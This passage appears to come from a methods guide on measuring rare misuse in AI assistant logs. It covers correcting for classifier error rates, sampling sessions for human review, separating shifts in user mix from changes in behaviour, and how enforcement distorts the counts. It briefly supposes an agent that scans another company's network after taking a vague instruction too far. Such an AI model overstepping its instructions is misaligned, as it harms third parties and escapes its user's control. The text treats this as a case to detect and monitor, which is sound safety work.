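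Now suppose the provider updates the classifier, which raises s to 90% and lowers f to 0.5%. With the same 633 fraud sessions, it flags 570 of them and 497 others, or 1.07% of the log. A chart of the raw counts would show fraud falling by nearly a third. With the new error rates, the formula gives 0.63% again. (A bridge ratio would remove the false drop but not the old classifier's errors.)

False positives can hide growth even if the classifier stays the same. If fraud doubles to 1.27%, the flagged share rises by only a third, from 1.5% to 2.0%.

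For rare categories, the false-positive rate f matters much more than the sensitivity s. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if the true share is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes the measured share about 90% too high, even with a sensitivity of 90%. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives. It normally reports the uncorrected figure and applies the correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured share. In the fraud example, f is two thirds of the measured share.

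Precision, the share of flags that reviewers confirm, changes with prevalence, so multiplying the flagged share by an earlier precision figure can hide growth. Precision is 34% before the fraud doubles and 51% after. Multiplying the new flagged share of 2.0% by the old 34% gives 0.68%, which misses almost all of the growth.

### Several categories at once

The two-category formula treats everything except fraud as one group with one false-positive rate. This fails if the classifier mistakes some other activities, harmless or harmful, for fraud more often than others. The table gives an invented example.

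| The classifier's label | Fraud sessions | Spam sessions | Other sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 80% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Spam | 10% | 80% | 0.4% |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 99.5% |

In June, 0.5% of sessions are fraud and 1% are spam, and the classifier labels 0.60% as fraud. In July, fraud stays at 0.5% but spam rises to 4%, and the share labelled fraud rises to 0.90%. The false-positive rate for fraud rises from 0.2% to 0.5% because the classifier mistakes some spam for fraud and there is now more spam. With June's error rates, the two-category formula would give an estimate of 0.87% for July's fraud.

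The remedy is to solve for all the shares together. Lipton and colleagues call their method black-box shift estimation, because it needs only the classifier's outputs. Let C_ij be the share of sessions in category j that the classifier labels i, as in the table, which is a confusion matrix. The share of the log with label i is then

q_i = Σ_j C_ij π_j

With three categories, this gives three equations for three unknown shares, with the solution π = C⁻¹q. Solving them recovers the 0.5% fraud and 4% spam shares exactly. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had described the same estimator in 1966.

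The method needs labelled examples of every category, so it can't count misuse that nobody has defined. It also needs C to be invertible. If the classifier assigns each label at the same rate to phishing and to genuine bank notices, two columns of C are identical and many different mixes fit the data equally well. The provider can then merge the two categories, or try using the classifier's probabilities instead of its final labels. If the columns are nearly identical, small errors in C or q cause large errors in the estimated shares.

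### Three changes in fraud

These corrections assume label shift, which means that the records within each category look the same as before, even if the categories' shares change. The classifier's error rates then stay the same, because its output depends only on the records. The table applies June's rates (s = 80%, f = 1%) to three possible changes in July. June's true share is 0.63%, and f stays at 1% in all three cases.

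| What changes in July | Sensitivity in July | Flagged share | Corrected with June's rates | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much of the same fraud | 80% | 2.00% | 1.27% | 1.27% |
| The same fraud moves from chat to an agent | 40% | 1.25% | 0.31% | 0.63% |
| The same fraud, reworded after account bans | 30% | 1.18% | 0.23% | 0.63% |

Label shift holds only in the first case. In the second, the classifier misses more fraud because an agent's session looks different from a chat, so fraud appears to have halved. The provider can fix this by measuring error rates on each surface, correcting each surface's count and adding the results. In the third case, the bans have only changed the wording of the fraud, but they seem to have removed nearly two thirds of it, and no set of labels from June can correct that error.

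Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting June's labelled records to match the estimated mix for July, then comparing them with July's records using maximum mean discrepancy. A large difference means that something other than the mix has changed. But this test is unlikely to detect new wording in a category that makes up 0.63% of sessions.

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) reports that many estimators worked well under label shift, but all of them got much worse when its assumptions failed.

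One alternative is to assume that the classifier's scores keep their meaning, so that if 30% of sessions scoring 0.7 were misuse in June, 30% of sessions scoring 0.7 in July are too. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) compared this assumption with label shift on a year of news comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. The choice of assumption affected the estimated share of toxic comments far more than sampling error did. For late 2022, it determined whether Twitter or Reddit seemed more toxic. In simulations, estimates made under the wrong assumption were still fairly accurate with a strong classifier, but a weak one gave an estimate of 98% when the true share was 33%.

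For misuse, neither assumption is safe for long. An estimate that assumes a given score always means the same probability of fraud would understate a surge in the same kind of fraud, because that probability rises when fraud becomes more common. Both assumptions fail if fraudsters learn to write messages that score low.

### Measuring the error rates again

A provider should measure s and f again after every release, but how it does this depends on what changed. If only the classifier changed, the provider can run the new version on sessions that reviewers have already labelled. Wu and Resnick did this when Perspective, the toxicity classifier they used, began giving many comments much lower scores in May 2022. They used comments labelled in August 2021 to work out what the new scores meant, without paying for new labels.

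If the product or its logging is new, reviewers can't use old sessions to check how the classifier handles the new records, so they have to label sessions from after the release. They should also label some sessions in every month without a release, since people can change their wording at any time.

Classifiers can differ substantially. Dobi and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's sensitivity was 18 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's in one of Pinterest's policy areas.

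*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly reused error rates can mislead. A language model graded two other models' answers to biology questions. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the grades with one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The grader was much worse at judging the first model's answers, and the correction amplified that difference. A provider that applies June's error rates to July's sessions takes the same risk, because the rates may differ between months as they did between models.

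Fiedler recommends reporting J, which is sensitivity (s) minus the false-positive rate (f), and how much it differs between the groups. J is the denominator of the correction, so a small J magnifies every error. For rare misuse, the provider should also report f. A classifier with s = 80% and f = 1% has the same J as one with s = 79.1% and f = 0.1%, but the second would produce far fewer false positives.

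### Choosing sessions for human review

Measuring sensitivity requires real cases, and a random sample contains few. At a prevalence of 0.63%, 2,000 random sessions include about 13 cases of fraud. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real-world use of language models, did only limited validation for its rarest categories. It argues that a classifier prone to false positives would have flagged far more conversations. That argument limits the false-positive rate f, but in the fraud example f could still be as high as 1.5%, which would mean there was no fraud at all.

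Reviewing only flagged sessions can't show what the classifier missed. The usual solution is stratified sampling, in which the provider groups sessions by the classifier's score and reviews a random sample from each group. Each reviewed session then represents a known number of others. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise, but *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that the estimate stays unbiased because humans decide the labels.

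Neyman allocation, a rule from 1934, gives each group a number of reviews proportional to N√[π(1 − π)], where N is the group's size and π the share of fraud in it. The provider has to guess these shares from a small pilot. With 2,000 reviews, it might look like this:

| Score | Sessions | Frauds among them | Reviews | Frauds found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (flagged) | 1,500 | 506 | 445 | 150 |
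| Middle | 8,500 | 100 | 575 | 7 |
| Low | 90,000 | 27 | 980 | 0.3 |

Reviewers now find about 157 frauds instead of 13, and the margin of error on the total share shrinks from ±0.35 percentage points to ±0.14. A random sample would need about 12,000 reviews to reach the same margin of error.

The weights are essential for estimating sensitivity because each fraud in the middle group represents about 15 sessions, while each one in the high group represents about 3. The classifier flagged 150 of the 157 frauds, so leaving out the weights would raise the estimate from 80% to over 95%.

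A similar mistake is to confuse the share of unflagged items that are real cases with the share of real cases that the classifier missed. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) reports a false-negative rate of 1.7%, but that figure is the share of unflagged posts that turned out to be private disclosures (6 of 361). If the same share of the 98,500 unflagged sessions in the fraud example were fraud, the classifier would have missed about 1,600 cases and caught 506, a sensitivity of only 24%.

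The low-score group is the weak point of this design. Reviewers will usually find no fraud there, but even if they find none in 980 sessions, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or 275 frauds among the 90,000 sessions. Sensitivity could then be as low as 57%. Reworded fraud would also end up in this group, so the provider shouldn't cut these reviews just because reviewers seldom find anything.

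Pinterest gives content with a higher risk score a higher chance of being sampled, instead of sampling from fixed groups. Dobi and colleagues report that this raised the share of violating items in their samples by a factor of 6 to 11. In their simulation, favouring high scores too strongly made the estimate's interval almost three times as wide, because a few sampled items with extreme weights dominated every estimate.

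### Adding a small labelled sample to a large automatic count

A provider can also measure the classifier's average error directly, without estimating s and f. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) takes the automatic estimate from the whole dataset and subtracts the average difference between the classifier's labels and human labels in a random sample. For example, suppose the classifier flags 1.5% of all sessions. In a random sample of 2,000 sessions, it flags 31, but reviewers find 13 frauds. The classifier overcounts by 18/2,000, or 0.9 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 0.6%.

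This method works no matter how bad the classifier is, as long as the sample comes from the same month's log. It helps most when the classifier is accurate and the category is common. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 human labels with the method and 449 without it.

Rare misuse is harder. In the fraud example, the classifier disagrees with reviewers on 1.1% of sessions, more than the total share of fraud, so subtracting its errors adds more noise than its labels remove. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the automatic labels a weight, λ, that depends on how informative they are:

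estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (flagged share in the log − flagged share in the sample)

Setting λ = 0 ignores the classifier, and setting λ = 1 gives the original method. The best value here is about 0.33. The table compares the methods for 2,000 reviews, using standard approximations.

| Method | 95% margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correction with s and f from the random sample | ±0.59 |
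| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.47 |
| Human labels alone | ±0.35 |
| PPI++ | ±0.30 |
| Human labels, stratified by score | ±0.14 |

The order of the first two agrees with *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which proves that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples. For rare misuse, however, the classifier helps most when it is used to choose which sessions people read. Keeping its probabilities can also help, since *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that they can make estimates more efficient than yes-or-no labels do.

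The correction with s and f can reuse old labels. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased when only prevalence changes, while prediction-powered inference with an old sample becomes biased. For example, if fraud doubles and the provider subtracts June's average error from July's count, it gets 1.13% instead of 1.27%.

"Prediction-Powered Inference" (Angelopoulos et al.) includes a method for label shift, where the proportions of the categories change but the examples within each category look the same as before. In a test that used labeled images from 2013 to count plankton in images from 2014, the method's interval contained the true count. It may be less reliable for misuse, because people can change how they write requests to avoid detection.

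### When the estimate is too uncertain to report

Suppose the provider's validation set has 100 known frauds and 200 other sessions, and the classifier flags 80 of the frauds and 2 of the others. Then s = 80% and f = 1%, so the corrected share is again 0.63%. But with only two false positives, the true f could easily be 0.3% or 3%. The interval formula that Lee and colleagues recommend gives a range of 0% to 2.1%, which is too wide to justify publishing 0.63% as the estimate.

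More sessions in the log would hardly reduce the uncertainty, because nearly all of it is in f. With 500 known frauds and 10,000 other sessions, the interval is 0.36% to 0.89%. Under a rule from Lee and colleagues, the best mix here is roughly 15 other sessions for each fraud.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows that a small labelled set can be enough for a common category. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of peer-review comments made similar points, and estimated the model's error rates from 164 human-labelled pairs. The model wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so the false-positive rate f could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. That range may be tolerable when many pairs are similar, but it would be useless for measuring fraud that occurs in one session out of 150.

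Growth can be easier to establish than prevalence. If the classifier and its error rates stay the same, f cancels when the provider subtracts one month from the next:

π₂ − π₁ = (p₂ − p₁) / (s − f)

If the flagged share rises from 1.5% to 2.0% between two logs of 100,000 independent sessions each, the provider can estimate the rise in fraud at 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points, even with the small validation set. The provider can report a rise of about that size, but not that fraud doubled, because the starting share of fraud could be anywhere from 0% to 2.1%. If the classifier changed between the months, f no longer cancels, and the provider can't tell from such a small validation set whether fraud rose or fell.

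The formula sometimes gives a negative share, which is impossible. If the classifier flags 0.9% of sessions and f is assumed to be 1%, the corrected share is −0.13%. Rounding this up to zero would hide evidence that f is probably out of date or poorly measured.

If the classifier flags nothing, the correction can't give a useful estimate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem with a language model that checked conversations between customers and transaction agents. The model flagged no conversations in one batch, and only human labels could put a limit on the true rate. If reviewers find no misuse in n random sessions, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true share is about 3/n. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) used this rule with 600 conversations to bound how often a mental-health chatbot's safeguards failed users at risk of suicide or self-harm. If 600 sessions contain no cases,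 the limit is 0.5%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 sessions with no cases.

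## When the users are not the same people

Suppose a provider has corrected for its classifier's errors and established that fraud rose from 0.50% to 0.80% of sessions. Existing users may be committing more fraud, or new users may be committing it at a higher rate. Most methods for dataset shift can't distinguish these cases, because they compare two months of records as if the same population had produced both. If existing users changed, the cause may be a product release or a trick that spread among them. If new users account for the rise, the provider should look at where they came from and how they signed up.

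### Twelve thousand Copilot users

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied both kinds of change in Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They drew two samples from April to September 2024. One contained 175,061 randomly chosen conversations, about 1,000 a day. The other contained all 812,650 conversations that 11,905 users had in those six months. A language model labelled each conversation by purpose and subject.

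In the daily samples, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten, while more complex research rose from 12.7% to 19.2% and writing tasks from 6.1% to 11.6%. People may have learned to give Copilot harder work, but the mix of users may also have changed.

To check whether individuals had changed their behavior, Hicke and Tomlinson divided each person's active days into four parts and compared the first part with the last. Individuals had changed little. Their messages became 6% to 10% more complex, and they completed at most 2% more tasks. Changes in the population were about three times as large, and differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. Among people who used Copilot on only one to four days, those who started later differed from those who started earlier in the same direction as the overall trend. New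 users had therefore caused most of the overall change.

In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied how 7,955 chatbot users worded their requests in about 140,000 sessions, and also found that habits form early. According to Hicke and Tomlinson, these patterns settled within the first three to five conversations. Zhu and colleagues found that users responded somewhat to new model versions, so habits aren't completely fixed.

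The Copilot study has a weakness in how it defines a new user. The data didn't mark anyone's first conversation, so Hicke and Tomlinson excluded everyone who had used Copilot between January and March. A user first seen in April had therefore been absent for at least three months, and one first seen in September for at least eight. The April group probably includes more returning occasional users, which could explain some of the difference between early and late arrivals. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) used a similar rule with a 60-day gap. It classed 17% of users as new and acknowledged that this was probably too high.

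The averages can also hide changes that matter for misuse. If 1% of users take up fraud and another 1% give it up, the average doesn't change. Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that users may change in different directions. Their results are good evidence that typical habits are stable, but we can learn little from them about whether a few people turned to misuse.

### Who is in WildChat

WildChat's users are unusual because they reached OpenAI's models through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, which probably attracted people who already knew a lot about AI. Hicke and Tomlinson compared the mix of tasks in WildChat with the mixes for light and heavy Copilot users, using a measure that is 0 when two mixes are identical. The score was 0.34 for light users and 0.26 for heavy users, so WildChat more closely resembles heavy use.

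Anthropic says that public chat datasets skew towards casual use, which seems to contradict this. Both claims can be true, because Anthropic is presumably comparing those datasets' users with its own, many of whom write code for a living, while Hicke and Tomlinson compare them with users of a search engine's chatbot.

Trends in WildChat don't carry over reliably to other products. Complex research became more common in Copilot but fell from 22.7% to 11.3% of WildChat tasks. The shifts that Seegmiller and Preum measured between periods of WildChat could also come partly from new users.

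After September 2024, automated traffic makes WildChat even harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues found that self-expression, which includes greetings and role play, was below 10% of Australian conversations for most of 2023 and 2024, then reached 60% in June 2025. They suggest that people may have broadened their use as they grew familiar with the system, but templated conversations surged in the same period. The most common template, with about 200,000 copies, sets up a playful chatbot for a group chat in an online game, and a classifier could easily label its conversations as chitchat. Greetings and chitchat in the Australian data averaged just 1.05 turns, as you'd expect if software were sending single requests. Nobody appears to have tested whether templated conversations explain the rise, but a simple check would be to remove them and recalculate the trend.

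### Evidence that individuals do change

Other studies have found larger changes in individual behaviour. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, asked 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories under European data-protection law and donate them. The histories contained about 138,000 conversations. The researchers measured how varied each person's topics were with Shannon diversity, usually defined as

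H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

where p_i is the share of topic i. The average rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 in mid-2025. By this formula, 1.0 is the diversity of someone who divides their conversations equally among 2.7 topics, and 1.7 corresponds to 5.5 topics.

This looks like the opposite of the Copilot result, where people tried 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task over time. But the donors weren't typical users. They needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity to take part, which excluded anyone who tried ChatGPT for a week and left. Heavier use can also raise the score without any change in interests, since somebody with two conversations in a month can't score above ln 2, or 0.69.

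Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, give stronger evidence. They collected histories from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and compared the first three active months with the last three for 449 long-term users. The two periods were typically 20 months apart. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points, and rose for 81% of these users. People who started at different times changed in parallel, so new arrivals can't explain the rise.

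An earlier paper with the same title, *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), found that the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%. More than two thirds of that growth occurred within groups of people who signed up at the same time.

These results don't refute the Copilot study, which covered another product and only six months. But they mean a provider can't assume its users' habits are fixed. For the category it cares about, it has to use its own logs to measure how much of a change comes from individuals changing their habits.

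### Survivorship and self-selection

In its March 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a conversation that Claude judged successful. The gap was 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined tasks, and 4 points when it also accounted for model, type of use and country.

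Anthropic compared different people in a single week and didn't follow anyone over time. People may learn to use Claude better, but Anthropic names two other possible explanations. People who chose to sign up early may always have been more skilled (self-selection), and people who got poor results may have left before the sample (survivorship bias).

An invented example shows how large survivorship bias can be. Suppose 1,000 people sign up. Half succeed in 50% of their conversations and half in 80%, so the average is 65%, and nobody ever improves. After six months, 200 of the first group and 400 of the second still use the product. If everyone has the same number of conversations, the average is now (200 × 50% + 400 × 80%)/600, or 70%. The average has risen 5 points without any learning, as large as the gap Anthropic found. Comparing people on the same tasks wouldn't remove this bias.

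Survivorship can make misuse look as if it declines with experience. If a provider bans fraudsters after a month or two, year-old accounts will contain little fraud even if no fraudster reformed.

The rule for choosing which users to follow can create a similar illusion. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) enrolled people who were among the top 1,000 users of ChatGPT's voice mode on any one day, then followed them. The paper notes that this may bias the results, because observation begins only after heavy use. Suppose 1,000 accounts each have a 10% chance of committing fraud in any month, and a provider follows the ones that do so in June. There will be about 100 of them, and only about 10 will commit fraud again in July. If the provider sent them a warning email on 1 July, it would seem to have stopped 90% of them even if it had no effect and about 100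 of the original 1,000 accounts still committed fraud that month. The provider should compare the warned accounts with similar accounts that got no warning.

### New sign-ups and missing students

The same Economic Index report shows that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes the change to students in some countries being on winter break during the sampled week, and to a rise in sign-ups from around February that brought in more casual users.

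For new users alone to lower the coursework share from 19% to 12%, total conversations would have had to grow by about 58%. This assumes that the original 19 coursework conversations in every 100 continued and that none of the added conversations were coursework (19/0.12 is about 158). Some newcomers were surely students, so the growth would have had to be larger. Anthropic doesn't say how much each cause contributed.

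Students who return from a break may resume buying essays or cheating in exams, so a category such as academic cheating would rise again in March. If the category's share fell because casual users joined, it wouldn't recover unless those users left. To distinguish the two causes, a provider can compare countries where term had started with countries where it hadn't, and look separately at accounts that existed in November.

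### Separating the mix from the rates

Suppose a provider has two groups of customers, and misuse makes up 0.4% of sessions on paid accounts and 1.4% on free ones. In June, 90% of sessions come from paid accounts, so the overall prevalence is

0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 1.4% = 0.50%

In July, a promotion brings in many free users, and the mix becomes 60% paid and 40% free. The prevalence is now

0.6 × 0.4% + 0.4 × 1.4% = 0.80%

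The share of sessions involving misuse has risen by more than half, though neither group's behavior has changed. The overall rate can rise even while both groups improve. If the July rates were 0.35% and 1.3%, the overall rate would still be 0.73%.

When the mix and the rates both change, the provider can divide the change between them. Let w(g) be group g's share of sessions and r(g) its rate of misuse, with 1 for June and 2 for July. A bar means the average of the two months. Then

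π₂ − π₁ = Σ_g [w₂(g) − w₁(g)] r̄(g) + Σ_g w̄(g) [r₂(g) − r₁(g)]

The first sum is the effect of the change in mix, and the second is the effect of the change in rates. Suppose the paid accounts' rate also rises in July, from 0.4% to 0.5%. The total rate is then 0.86%, up 0.36 points. The change in mix accounts for 0.3 × (1.40 − 0.45), or 0.285 points, and the higher paid rate accounts for 0.75 × 0.1, or 0.075 points. The rate effect would be 0.09 points using June's mix instead of the average, or 0.06 points using July's. Any of these conventions is valid, but the provider should use the same one every month.

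The extra misuse in a mix effect is still real and can still do harm. The decomposition only shows where to look for its cause. If the promotion adds 50,000 free sessions to an original 100,000, misuse sessions grow from 500 to 1,200. Reviewers then have more than twice as much work, and there may be more than twice as many victims.

The result also depends on the groups the analyst chooses. "Free accounts" may include hobbyists who misuse the product in 0.2% of sessions and marketing firms that do so in 5%. If the promotion mostly attracted marketing firms, the rate for free accounts would rise, and the formula would count this as a change in conduct. Separating hobbyists from marketing firms might show that only the mix had changed. The groups should come from information that doesn't depend on misuse, such as country or sign-up date, because dividing accounts into "suspicious" and "ordinary"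 would make the result circular.

### Reweighting

The provider can also weight July's sessions so that their mix matches June's, instead of calculating each group's rate separately. Each session in group g gets the weight w₁(g)/w₂(g), which is the group's share in June divided by its share in July. In the example, that is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 for paid sessions and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for free ones. The weighted prevalence for July is 0.50%, the same as June's, because conduct hasn't changed. An analyst can use the same weights in other comparisons, such as a two-sample test of whether the texts differ once the groups have the same shares.

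The weights make the comparison less precise. A standard approximation for the number of equally weighted sessions that would give the same precision is

n_eff = (Σ_i a_i)² / Σ_i a_i²

where a_i is the weight of session i. Here, 100,000 sessions are worth about 73,000. That is a modest loss, but more extreme weights cause much bigger ones.

Reweighting fails for a group with no earlier members. Suppose the product launches in a new country in July, and that country provides 20% of that month's sessions. To match June's mix, these sessions get a weight of 0/0.2 = 0, so any fraud among them disappears from the comparison. The provider can't match June to July's mix either, because the new country has no June sessions to reweight. More data from other countries wouldn't show what people in the new one would have done in June.

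A group with very few earlier members is almost as bad as one with none. If 50 of June's 100,000 sessions came from that country, each would need a weight of 0.2/0.0005 = 400 to represent July's share. One fraudulent session among the 50 would add 0.4 percentage points to the estimated prevalence. It's better to report the new country separately and compare June with July for the other countries.

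In the Copilot results, later users differed from earlier ones even when they were active on the same number of days, so matching months by activity level wouldn't have made the users comparable. If an analyst also groups users by sign-up date, reweighting can't be used for people who signed up in July, because that group has no users in earlier months.

### Following cohorts

A cohort is a group of people who started at about the same time, and a cohort panel follows each one from month to month. The table gives invented misuse rates for three cohorts with the same number of sessions.

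| Signed up in | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| June | – | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| July | – | – | 1.4% |
| All sessions | 0.40% | 0.65% | 0.90% |

The overall rate more than doubles, but the rate in each row stays constant, so the rise comes from new users. If the rate had risen in every row in July, the cause would more likely be something that affected everyone, such as a product release or a change in the classifier.

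A cohort's overall usage can still change when no member's behavior does, because some members leave. The provider can check for this by comparing the people active in both June and July with those who left after June. It should also add each month's new users to the panel, because a panel of only May's users won't include fraud by people who join in July.

Even a perfect panel can't always separate the effects of current date, sign-up date and tenure, because tenure is the current date minus the sign-up date. Suppose misuse rises by 0.1 points a month in every cohort. Something may be changing for all users at that rate, or each user's misuse may grow by 0.1 points with every month of tenure while each new monthly cohort starts 0.1 points higher than the last. Both explanations produce the same table. The provider needs other evidence to choose between them, such as a release that reached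 only some accounts.

Measuring rare misuse also requires very large panels. If one account in a thousand commits fraud, a random panel as large as the Copilot one would contain about 12 fraudulent accounts, and the loss of two could look like a trend. A sample is enough for common activities, but the provider may have to follow every account to track fraud. Following accounts requires linking each person's records across months, which increases the harm if someone gains access to the data. Storing only monthly counts for each cohort reduces that harm.

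### When an account is not a person

All these methods depend on linking records from the same person, and the links in logs are often wrong. WildChat identifies users only by internet address, which several people may share, so Hicke and Tomlinson excluded addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, and those with more than 161 conversations. This removed 3,099 addresses, under 0.2% of the total, but about 21% of the conversations. The rule is reasonable for studying ordinary habits, but in a study of misuse it could remove the most important evidence, because an address with thousands of conversations may belong to a university or to a spam operation.

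The opposite mistake is to count one person as many. Karnam and colleagues report that nearly 95% of WildChat users have only one conversation. Some of them left after a single try, but others probably came back from a different address. This would inflate the number of new users and make habits look less stable.

Accounts with logins identify users more reliably, but families and small firms share them. If five people use an account equally and one of them commits fraud in every session they start, 20% of the account's sessions involve fraud, and the account looks like one person who occasionally commits fraud. Banning it would stop the fraudster but also remove four innocent people.

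Accounts can also change hands. Some accounts found with Clio resold access to Claude, which shows that the person typing may not be the account's owner. If a new person takes over an account in July, a cohort panel will show an existing user whose behavior suddenly changed. When an account's language, topics and working hours all change and stay changed, the provider should treat it as possibly having a new user, though the original user could have moved abroad and changed jobs.

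How a provider should count the users of an automated account depends on what it wants to know. The game chatbot in WildChat may have served thousands of players, but one developer probably wrote its template. If that template contained a harmful instruction, the provider would have one decision to investigate, but thousands of people might be affected. A provider should record the customer that runs the software and, where possible, an anonymous identifier for each person the software serves.

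Agents weaken the connection further. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic is an extreme case, but it shows that a person may see little of an agent's work.

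If an agent scans another company's network, the person behind the account may have asked for it, may have given a vague instruction that the agent took too far, or may not know that it happened. These cases call for different responses, but they look the same in a log that records only the account. Agents can also start further sessions on their own. If a typical request led to 5 sessions last month and 50 this month, the number of sessions has grown tenfold even though the same users made the same number of requests. It would help to record whether a person, a schedule or another agent started each session, and to link each session to the original request.

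### How enforcement changes the data

When banned users return under new accounts, a fraud cluster can seem to have ended, and a cohort panel can reverse which group has the higher fraud rate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 existing accounts commit fraud, and the provider bans 80 of them at the end of June. In July, the people behind all 80 register again, along with 2,000 genuine newcomers, 10 of whom commit fraud.

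| Accounts | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Existing accounts | 100 of 10,000 (1.0%) | 20 of 9,920 (0.2%) |
| New accounts | – | 90 of 2,080 (4.3%) |
| All accounts | 100 of 10,000 (1.0%) | 110 of 12,000 (0.9%) |

Only 10 of the 110 fraudsters are new, although the separate rows for existing and new users make it seem that existing users have almost stopped committing fraud and new users are the problem. Total fraud is a better guide here because it doesn't depend on knowing who is behind each account. Investigators may be able to link some returning users to their old accounts, but a false link can make an innocent person look like a repeat offender.

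Faster bans can also move session counts and account counts in opposite directions. Suppose 100 people each run ten fraud sessions in June from one account. In July, the provider starts banning accounts after two fraud sessions, and each person goes through three accounts. Fraud sessions fall from 1,000 to 600, while fraudulent accounts rise from 100 to 300 and the number of people stays at 100. A report that gives only one of these figures could show fraud falling, tripling or staying the same. If the aim is to reduce harm, the number of sessions is probably the most useful figure, provided the remaining sessions are no more harmful than before.

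The records also become less informative. A blocked session may end after one message, so the log doesn't include what the person would have asked next. Clusters that depended on long exchanges can break up, and a classifier trained on complete fraud sessions may miss the shorter ones. The provider can reduce this problem by recording when and why it interrupted a session, then measuring the classifier's error rates separately for interrupted sessions.

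Ordinary users react too. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* found that people used an assistant less after an unhelpful interaction. Mistaken refusals probably have the same effect. If a new filter wrongly refuses many security researchers, some of them will leave, and the misuse rate in the hacking category will rise because real attacks make up a larger share of the remaining sessions.

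An experiment could separate some of these effects, but a provider can't ethically let known fraudsters keep operating for a month as a comparison group. It can test milder measures, such as the wording of a warning for borderline cases, on a random half of accounts. For bans, it has to rely on weaker comparisons, such as the same category before and after a policy change.

### What happened to Google Flu Trends

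A product can change behaviour even when nobody is trying to stop misuse. Starting in 2008, Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate how many Americans had flu. According to *Social media*, an article on tracking disease outbreaks, Google compared 50 million common searches with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and kept the 45 that matched best. Early reports put its accuracy at 97%.

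By February 2013, Google Flu Trends was predicting more than double the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the CDC reported. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) point to changes Google had made to its own search engine as an explanation. Google suggests searches based on what other people have searched for, which can make common searches more common. The system's errors closely followed searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold. Google's suggestions may have led more people to make these searches, even if no more of them were ill.

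*Social media* instead attributes the overestimates to news coverage that made healthy people search for flu, and to the system confusing flu with similar illnesses. Both explanations may be partly right. But a burst of news usually passes within weeks, and the overestimates continued from 2011 to 2013. In a later article, excerpted by infoDOCKET (2015), the researchers describe a persistent pattern of good performance for two to three years followed by serious failure. That pattern fits a gradually changing product better than a single panic. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

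AI assistants can influence their users much more directly. In the histories that Karnam and colleagues collected, the share of multi-turn conversations in which people followed at least one suggestion from ChatGPT rose from about 11% to almost 50%, and much of the increase came after the release of GPT-4o. Suppose an assistant starts offering to draft a letter whenever it answers a question about unpaid bills. Letters demanding payment will become more common in the log, and some will concern debts that don't exist. People who accept the offer for a fake debt are still committing fraud, but the product has changed how often they do it through the assistant. A provider can study this by recording whether the user or the model first proposed each task.

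Lazer and colleagues found that even three-week-old CDC figures predicted current flu levels better than Google Flu Trends did. Combining the two and recalibrating regularly worked better than using either alone. Human reviews can correct an automatic misuse count in a similar way, but they cover only what the log contains, whereas the CDC's figures came from outside Google. Reports from banks and fraud victims would be a closer equivalent, though they often arrive months late and seldom identify which AI system, if any, the fraudster used.
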